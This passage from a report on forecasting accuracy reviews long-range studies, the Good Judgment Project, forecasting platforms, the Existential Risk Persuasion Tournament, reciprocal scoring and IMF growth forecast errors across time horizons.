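The follow-up shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence about how common that is. Tetlock and colleagues say that few people in the 1980s and 1990s expected to find skill at 25 years, so long-range questions were only occasionally added to a project about something else. The forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding anything closer to zero than to 10% down to 0%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding had little effect on the Brier scores, but the study cannot show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, which matters a great deal when the risk is of a disaster.

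There were also few outcomes. All the nuclear events occurred in three countries, and Ethiopia was involved in three of the nine border changes. The main statistical test of the proliferation specialists' advantage compared scores on 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon. Most of the countries appear in both years, and all appear at three horizons, so the combinations provide far fewer than 126 independent pieces of evidence. The specialists' lead is probably less certain than the test implies.

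Easy cases such as Sweden, which was simple to rule out, don't explain why specialists beat generalists. Tetlock and colleagues checked this by looking only at harder cases: first the three countries that did test weapons, then those three plus Iran, and then a wider set that included Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists kept their lead each time. The choice of an unusually predictable subject might still explain that lead. The researchers concede that they picked slow-moving variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period was calm.

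They also tested how much the result depended on how history turned out. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had built one as well, it would have been slightly smaller. But nuclear war would have changed the result completely. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others gave it 13% and 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists had the better (lower) Brier score on these questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear weapon had been used in combat between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. We can't tell from one history whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

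Tetlock and colleagues extended the decline beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On that curve, the border forecasters stop doing better than always saying 50% a little after year 50, while the proliferation specialists still do better at year 100. These results are extrapolated from three horizons, and a forecaster could do worse than the base rate long before doing worse than always saying 50%, which is a weaker benchmark.

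Many of the project's other questions have now come due. In 2019 Muehlhauser expected most of its forecasts, including most of the 25-year ones, to resolve by 2022, and the rest by 2026. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025), a publication list updated to March 2026, includes the study of nuclear weapons and borders but no paper since 2017 that scores the remaining questions. Scoring them could show whether the proliferation result is typical or reflects a lucky choice of subject.

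### Old predictions about technology

Researchers can also get long-range evidence without waiting by checking old predictions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the results in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Overall, the judges rated about 45% of the predictions as accurate. They gave high marks to the predictions of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

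Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more successes. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which the two men gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That range runs from 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a chance above 83%, and if so, they were far too confident.

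Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, so the forecasters might still have been good at telling likely innovations from unlikely ones. A list on which 45% of items came true shows remarkable foresight if well-informed people in 1967 would have given the average item a 10% chance, but none if they would have said 60%. Nobody polled such people at the time, so there is no baseline. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them.

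In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for better studies of this kind. He found a few systematic ones, including work by Fye and colleagues (2013) and by Kott and Perconti (2018), who assessed forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The studies all had many of the same problems, and he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts.

The first difficulty is deciding what a forecast meant. A 1977 prediction that the average American car would travel 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough to check. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is too vague, because people disagree about how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check decades later. Someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by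 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. The forecasters also often had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

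Careful scoring after the fact can introduce new errors. Open Philanthropy paid the researchers behind the 2013 study to evaluate more than 400 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and Open Philanthropy describes some strange verdicts that resulted. In 1975 someone predicted which antennas would make up the deep-space communication stations in 1985. The description was correct, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been in place in 1972. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the rate had passed 55% in 1985, five years before the predicted date. Other predictions, such as that fusion would not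 be a significant source of energy in 2000, did not say when anything would first happen. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from this later study, though other researchers could reuse its collection of forecasts.

The results of even a flawless study might not apply well to a different kind of forecast. Muehlhauser compared the questions in Tetlock's project with predictions his own colleagues made when recommending grants. Tetlock wrote his questions carefully, with exact answers and usually with past cases that could supply a base rate. The grantmakers wrote their predictions quickly and often vaguely, and they seldom had a base rate. These differences suggest that the grantmakers would be less accurate than Tetlock's experts. But many of them had practised calibration and knew Tetlock's findings, and some of their grants relied on stable trends, which are easier to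 predict than elections. An official who rates plans for a harbour district is probably more like the grantmakers than Tetlock's experts, because officials and grantmakers both judge other people's proposals that have few close precedents.

Muehlhauser thinks the ideal evidence would come from experiments that test several forecasting methods on a large number of varied, precisely worded questions. Such an experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years to produce its first results.

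## Forecasting tournaments and public platforms

Forecasts that come due within months give researchers results much sooner. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

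### How the Good Judgment Project worked

The researchers also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which included advice to start from base rates. They had some volunteers forecast alone and others in teams. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy in all four years.

At the end of each year the researchers took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams together for the following year. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If they had merely been lucky, most of them would have fallen back towards the average.

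The project's official forecasts combined many people's answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. An algorithm then usually moved the average towards 0% or 100%, because people with different evidence know more together than any of them does alone. It raised the odds to a power. For example, squaring the odds turns an average of 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9). The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

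*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. These included a control group, the rival university teams, and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

### Why the questions were short

Most of the project's forecasts had a horizon of one to six months, according to Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives a similar range of a few weeks to several months. IARPA wanted to improve analysts' probability judgements, so it needed questions that would resolve soon and show forecasters how accurate they had been. Ranking forecasters every year also requires enough questions that resolve within the year.

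IARPA also controlled how hard the questions were by using events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. This ruled out questions nobody can answer better than anyone else, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, and questions everybody gets right, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow.

This filter suits a contest meant to separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it leaves out rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of the project's methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare events must be for that to happen, because nobody had tested the methods on such events. So an official worried about a one-in-a-hundred chance that a harbour plan bankrupts the city can't assume that a superforecaster would judge that risk well.

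### Accuracy a year ahead

In an unpublished report to IARPA, the Good Judgment Project compared forecasters' accuracy at different times before a question closed. Open Philanthropy published the chart, which covers yes-or-no questions from the last three years of the tournament. Muehlhauser reads it as showing, roughly, how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

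The chart plots the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happens than to a randomly chosen event that doesn't. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell the events apart and 1 for someone who always ranks them correctly. It measures discrimination but not calibration, so a forecaster who halved every probability would get the same score.

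Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give a rough idea of how much better superforecasters are than ordinary forecasters at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, on questions like IARPA's. Suppose forecasters raise an alarm whenever their probability passes a threshold set to catch half of the events that happen. Superforecasters would then raise false alarms for about 16% of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters for about 31%.

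Kokotajlo quotes a similar finding from *Superforecasting* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. He warns that this might not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather loses its value in days while information about the climate can stay useful for decades.

The flat stretch between 125 and 375 days is good evidence that foresight need not decline steadily, but it covers only about eight months. Muehlhauser thinks it is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, and adds that we can't know. The flat stretch is also compatible with a sharp fall in the second or third year. Most questions ran for six months or less, so the few open more than a year may have been unusual, and part of the flatness could come from comparing different questions.

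The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* kept most of their modest discrimination at three to five years, though on different questions, so the poor result for ordinary forecasters doesn't set a general limit of one year either. A five-year plan for a harbour district has a horizon ten to sixty times as long as that of a typical tournament question, so neither group's tournament record applies to it directly.

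### When longer forecasts look better

Public forecasting websites have longer records. PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, let anyone post a question, make forecasts and judge the outcome. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has stricter rules for wording and resolving questions. Hobbyists make most of the forecasts on both.

For the think tank Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon collected 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people. He calculated their Brier scores, as well as the scores the same forecasts would have had if they had been perfectly calibrated:

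| Forecast horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts of events more than five years away scored better than forecasts of events in the coming year, but the last column suggests that people weren't better at predicting distant events. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts score better when they are closer to 0% or 100%, and the actual scores are worse than the perfectly calibrated ones by nearly the same amount in every row, between 0.022 and 0.024. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from people giving more extreme probabilities at long range, as one would expect if the long-range questions were easier.

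This can hide a real decline. Suppose people forecast whether the mayor's party will win the 2032 election and whether the port will still be open that year. Most make the election forecast shortly before the vote but the port forecast many years ahead.

| Question | Under 1 year ahead | Over 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 0.18 (90 forecasts) | 0.24 (10 forecasts) |
| Port | 0.04 (10 forecasts) | 0.10 (90 forecasts) |
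| Both together | 0.166 | 0.114 |

On each question, the early forecasts are worse than the late ones by 0.06. But the early forecasts have a better average across both questions, because 90% of them are about the port, which is easy to predict. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, found signs of the same thing in real forecasts. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). When niplav compared whole questions, longer-running ones had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, while the difference on Metaculus could easily have been chance. But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both sites.

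niplav suggests that people tend to ask long-range questions about things like population and climate, which are easier to forecast than markets and elections. This is the likeliest explanation for the PredictionBook result, though neither niplav nor Dillon measured how hard the questions were. Dillon did check whether more experienced users had made the long-range forecasts, and found too little difference to matter.

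The within-question rate of decline can't be extrapolated to long horizons. The Brier score worsened by an average of about 0.003 for each extra day of horizon on Metaculus and 0.0025 on PredictionBook. At that pace it would reach 1, the worst possible score, after about a year. Accuracy probably changes so fast because the answer often becomes obvious in the last weeks before a question resolves, and half of the forecasts on each site had a horizon of about four months or less.

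niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become almost random. For the PredictionBook forecasts, one type of curve put that point 18 years ahead and another put it less than a day ahead. The data fitted both curves about equally well, so they can't settle how far ahead people can see.

In Dillon's analysis of 798 Metaculus questions, forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, as one would expect. The Brier score was 0.151 for horizons under a year and about 0.168 for longer ones. These scores are for the site's "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The community was underconfident at every horizon, meaning that it would have scored better with probabilities further from 50%. This fits the Good Judgment Project's practice of making combined forecasts more extreme.

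### Expecting too much to happen

Dillon found a bias that changes with the horizon. On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger for forecasts more than a year ahead. He used half of the PredictionBook forecasts by regular users to estimate how to correct the bias. For a stated probability p, the corrected probability was

0.94p − 0.02 for horizons under a year

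0.86p − 0.11 for horizons over five years

The correction changes a 60% forecast to about 55% if the event is less than a year away, but to about 41% if it is more than five years away. Dillon advises against relying on the exact numbers, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated when he tested them on the other half of the data.

One possible cause is that people neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions were about whether some particular thing would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake with their scenarios for the break-up of Canada. If an official overrates every harbour plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but it can change if some plans sound more plausible than they should.

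People who made more forecasts tended to score better. The 615 people who made only one forecast scored 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while the 76 who made more than 100 scored 0.153. This doesn't show that practice made people more accurate, because less accurate people may have given up sooner. Among those 76, the last 50 forecasts scored about the same as the first 50, although the questions may have become harder.

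### A tournament about the next hundred years

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tried to apply tournament methods to much longer horizons. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The questions were due to resolve in 2024, 2030, 2050 or 2100. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

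The two groups disagreed widely about the long run. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion, despite payments for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but these participants might have had sound reasons to expect AI to become dangerous only later. If the explanation is right, a long horizon makes a judge less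 careful as well as less informed.

The experts and superforecasters also differed in ways that make them hard to compare. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about risks from AI. A reader commenting on the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a tournament were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

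### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 according to what happens in 2100. Reciprocal scoring tries to get around this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide people with good records into two separate groups and base each person's prize on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and judge well should do best by working out the true answer.

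Their model makes this more precise. Let f be a person's forecast, θ (theta) the truth and m the average of other people's forecasts. The person chooses f and an amount of effort e to get the highest expected value of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

Here α is how much the person cares about being right, π is the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best f is a weighted average of the person's estimates of θ and m. In the model, everyone's information is noisy but unbiased, so the two estimates are the same and the person does best to report an honest estimate of the truth. A larger prize makes extra effort worthwhile.

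Forecasters no longer do best by being honest if they expect the others to share a bias. Suppose two groups are forecasting how many jobs the harbour tram will bring, and one forecaster expects the other group to be 100 jobs too low. If this forecaster cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best forecast is 75 jobs below their honest estimate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that groups with strong records are unlikely to have such a bias, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many topics. This argument is weaker for distant outcomes, because the superforecasters earned their records on questions about the near future.

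Forecasters could also coordinate on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too.

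Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021 they tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. Each participant answered ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes. The reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, where lower is better, the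 median scores were −0.53 for prizes based on outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when both are possible. But all its questions resolved within a month, and no experiment can yet show whether the method produces accurate forecasts for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be very valuable even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

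### The first results, and the surprise of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

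Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the trend.

Participants were badly surprised by AI. They had estimated how likely various levels of performance were on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The average probabilities they had given to what happened were:

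| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones, but that mistake still happened within three years.

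The Olympiad question also shows that reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that most of the panel shares. Anyone scored against the superforecasters would have done well by saying about 2%, and badly by giving gold a high probability.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with predictions of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. An evaluator couldn't have corrected both errors by being more optimistic, or more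 pessimistic, about technology in general.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the best short-run forecasters don't share a particular view of the long run. They may still be better at predicting it, but that can't be checked until the long-run outcomes are known. The questions due in 2030 will allow a first comparison between accuracy over two or three years and accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

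The Forecasting Research Institute also began collecting AI forecasts more often in November 2025, when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month. If the surveys repeat the same questions as the outcomes approach, researchers could measure how accuracy changes with time horizon without mixing easy questions with hard ones.

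## The record of economic forecasts

Economic forecasts are the cleanest record of how accuracy falls over the first few years, because economists have forecast the same quantities at regular intervals for decades. Each spring and autumn the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) in almost all of its 190 member countries, for the current year and each of the next five. The firm Consensus Economics has polled professional forecasters every month since October 1989, and by the end of a year it has 24 monthly forecasts of that year's growth. Researchers can compare forecasts of a single quantity at many horizons, whereas public forecasting sites mix easy questions with hard ones. They can also use the quantity's own average as a baseline.

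### How many quarters ahead

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned the idea of a content horizon into a statistical test. They call a forecast f of an outcome y informative if

average of (y − f)² < variance of y

As in Galbraith's definition, the baseline on the right-hand side is always forecasting the average.

One version of the test checks whether the gap between the two sides is too large to be due to chance. Another checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated, since an informative forecast should tend to be high when the outcome is high. Both versions start with the current quarter, for which no growth figure exists yet, and move ahead one quarter at a time until the forecasts fail. The limit is the last horizon at which the forecasts pass.

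Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, report the limits for the average Consensus Economics forecast, mostly from 1996 to 2016. The forecasts reached six quarters ahead, and the limits in quarters were:

| | Growth: error test | Growth: correlation test | Inflation: error test | Inflation: correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Euro area | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
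| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Inflation looks easier to predict than growth because the two are measured differently. The growth figures compare each quarter with the one before, while the inflation figures compare it with the same quarter a year earlier and so add up four quarterly changes. An inflation forecast three quarters ahead therefore still includes the current quarter's price change. The forecasts stop being informative at four quarters ahead, when that change drops out, which suggests that forecasters can predict the current quarter's price change but not the next quarter's. Measured the same way, growth may be slightly more predictable than inflation.

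The limits are rough estimates, although they are stated as whole numbers. Italy's limit for growth is one quarter by one test and five by the other. With only about 80 quarters of data, forecasts can contain some information and still fail the tests. Breitung and Knüppel also calculated the baseline average from the same years as the outcomes, which gave the baseline the advantage of hindsight.

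Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons from statistical models instead of surveys. They used data from 1969 to 2004 on 19 Canadian and American series, including interest rates, trade balances and government deficits. According to Breitung and Knüppel, Galbraith and Tkacz's forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, but their forecasts of growth over a whole year were informative about four quarters ahead. Galbraith and Tkacz also found that many published studies include forecasts well beyond the content horizon, which weather forecasters seldom make.

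More data may not extend the maximum horizon of economic forecasts. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* tested models that condense many economic series into a few common factors. The models improved short-range forecasts of growth and investment, but the paper found no evidence that they extended the maximum horizon.

### Annual growth and the 18-month limit

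Forecasts of a calendar year's growth stay informative for longer, partly because annual growth compares one year's average GDP with the previous year's. Suppose a country's GDP is 100, 102, 104 and 106 in the four quarters of one year, an average of 103, and then stays at 106 throughout the next. Annual growth in the second year is 2.9%, even though GDP did not rise during that year. A forecaster who knows the first year's figures can predict that 2.9% by assuming that GDP will stay at 106.

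In *How far ahead can we forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri studied the Consensus Economics forecasts of annual growth in 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004 and concluded that they have little value beyond 18 months. In most countries, forecasts made 18 months before the end of the target year were no more accurate than those made at 24 months. Forecasters hardly revised their numbers in between, and in several countries their initial forecast for every year was between 2% and 3%. The most useful information arrived about a year before the end of the target year, because news at that point can affect all four quarters, whereas an event in November can affect only the last few weeks.

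Isiklar and Lahiri compared the forecasts with the rule that growth will be the same as the year before, and the results varied widely between countries. In seven of the 18 countries, forecasts made about two years ahead beat the rule. In Ireland and Portugal, forecasters did not beat it until 10 or 11 months before the end of the year being forecast. But the comparison is unfair to forecasters at long horizons, because the rule uses a growth figure they don't have yet. Someone forecasting 2001's growth in January 2000, for example, does not know the growth of 2000. When Isiklar and Lahiri instead used a ten-year average or the growth of two years earlier, the forecasters were more accurate in most cases at every horizon.

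So the 18-month limit mainly marks when new information starts to arrive. Forecasts made before then may still reflect some knowledge of slower changes, such as shifts in a country's normal growth rate. Over the 1990s, forecasters gradually raised their two-year-ahead forecasts for Ireland, which was booming, and lowered them for Japan.

### The IMF's five-year forecasts

Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, checked the IMF's forecasts for 2004 to 2017. For the median country in each group, in percentage points of annual growth, they found:

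| When the IMF made the forecast | Typical error, advanced economies | Typical error, emerging and low-income economies | Average bias, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the same year | 0.7 | 1.2–1.5 | 0.1 too low |
| Spring of the year before | 1.8 | just over 2 | about zero |
| Two years ahead | about 1.8 | about 2 | 0.3 too high |
| Three to five years ahead | about 1.8 | about 2 | 0.5 too high |

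Nearly all the growth in the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) comes in the first year and a half. A forecast for five years ahead is about as accurate as one for two years ahead because both are about as accurate as predicting the long-run average.

Celasun and colleagues used a fairer baseline, each country's past average as known at the time. For the current year, the IMF's mean squared error was at least 40% lower than the baseline's in three quarters of countries. For forecasts made in the spring of the year before, the past average was more accurate than the IMF in about a quarter of countries. For forecasts three to five years ahead, it was more accurate in close to half.

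Which countries seem hard to forecast depends on whether errors are judged by size alone or relative to how much growth varies. Fuel exporters had the largest errors, about 3.7 percentage points three to five years ahead, but their growth also varies the most. Relative to that variation, the IMF forecast them better than it forecast other countries. Advanced economies had the smallest errors, but for about half of them, the IMF's forecast from the spring of the year before was no more accurate than the past average.

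Longer-range forecasts are too optimistic for many countries, but not all. At three to five years, Celasun and colleagues found statistically significant overprediction in more than a quarter of countries and underprediction in about 6%. Forecasts for developing Asia were often too pessimistic. Forecasters may be too optimistic partly because they assume a weak economy will soon return to full capacity. In about a third of advanced economies, growth forecasts tended to be too high when the IMF thought there was spare capacity.

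Bias explains only a small part of the error in a typical country. If the typical error is 2 points and the forecasts are 0.5 points too high on average, removing the bias would lower the error to √(2² − 0.5²), or about 1.94. But in a quarter of countries, the bias at three to five years was more than 1 point. Removing a bias of 1 point would lower a 2-point error to about 1.73.

Many countries' errors also had a common source. At the five-year horizon, growth in close to 40% of economies tended to fall short of the forecast when China's did. Averaging forecasts for many countries can't remove this shared error.

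The IMF's forecasts have improved, but mostly at short range. Compared with 1990–2003, the median country's typical error fell by about 0.7 points for forecasts made in the autumn of the same year, and by about 0.3 points for forecasts made four and five years ahead. Private forecasts from Consensus Economics were about as accurate as the IMF's for the current and next year.

### Downturns and reactions to news

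All these figures make the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were, because Celasun and colleagues left out 2009, the worst year of the global financial crisis, along with years of major natural disasters and wars. They did this to judge forecasting methods under normal conditions, which is reasonable for improving the methods, but a plan also has to work under abnormal ones.

Deep slumps are also more common than booms of the same size. Celasun and colleagues cite an IMF count of 58 episodes, with low points in 1994 or later, in which GDP per person fell by at least 20%. This imbalance can make sensible forecasts look optimistic. Suppose growth is 3% in nine years out of ten and −5% in the tenth. A forecaster who always predicts 3% is right nine times out of ten, but growth averages 2.2%, so the forecasts are on average 0.8 percentage points too high. Rare slumps don't fully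 explain the IMF's optimism, because it remained after Celasun and colleagues removed the worst years.

Forecasters can miss a slowdown even late in the year it happens. The American economy slowed suddenly in 1995, and Isiklar and Lahiri note that forecasters still seriously overestimated that year's growth a month before the year ended. The IMF predicted too much growth going into the 2009 crisis and too little during the recovery. Celasun and colleagues think the low forecasts may have been an attempt to compensate for the earlier high ones.

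Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that IMF forecasts for over 150 countries and more than ten variables overreact to news, more so at longer horizons and for variables whose changes fade quickly. The journal version, *Asymmetric overreaction* (2025), reports that the forecasts react more strongly to good news than to bad, which would push them towards optimism.

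A small calculation shows why overreaction could grow with the horizon. Suppose growth this year is 1 point above its average, and 40% of any deviation carries over to the next year. The right forecast is then 0.4 points above average for next year and 0.06 points above average for three years ahead. A forecaster who thinks 70% carries over will forecast 0.7 and 0.34 points above average for the same years. The predicted deviation is less than twice the right size for next year but more than five times the right size for three years ahead.

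The evidence on short-range forecasts is less consistent. Isiklar and Lahiri found that the average private forecast responds to news too slowly, in stages, and Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF repeated its recent short-range errors in many emerging and low-income countries. These studies used different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict Aktuğ and Rezghi. But an evaluator can't correct economic forecasts just by making them respond less to news.

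### Ranges that hold for 25 years

Long-range forecasts do better when they give a range instead of a single number. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models can give reasonably well-calibrated ranges for 10 and 25 years ahead. An earlier version, Lunsford and West (2024), gives the details and also covers a 50-year horizon.

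Lunsford and West took ten variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries, for a total of 136 series of about 150 years each. For growth in GDP per person, they first used a model and the data for 1871–1918 to forecast a range for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved the starting point forward by one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. They designed the ranges to contain the true average 68% of the time.

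Two of the six models illustrate the results. One assumes that a variable drifts back towards its average, and it suited growth, inflation, population growth and share returns. The other is a random walk, which takes the latest value as its central forecast, and it suited interest rates, exchange rates and the share of GDP that goes to investment. The table gives the percentage of ranges that contained the true average in the median series, followed by the span that covers the middle half of the series:

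| Model and variables | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to average (growth, inflation and similar) | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Random walk (interest rates and similar) | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

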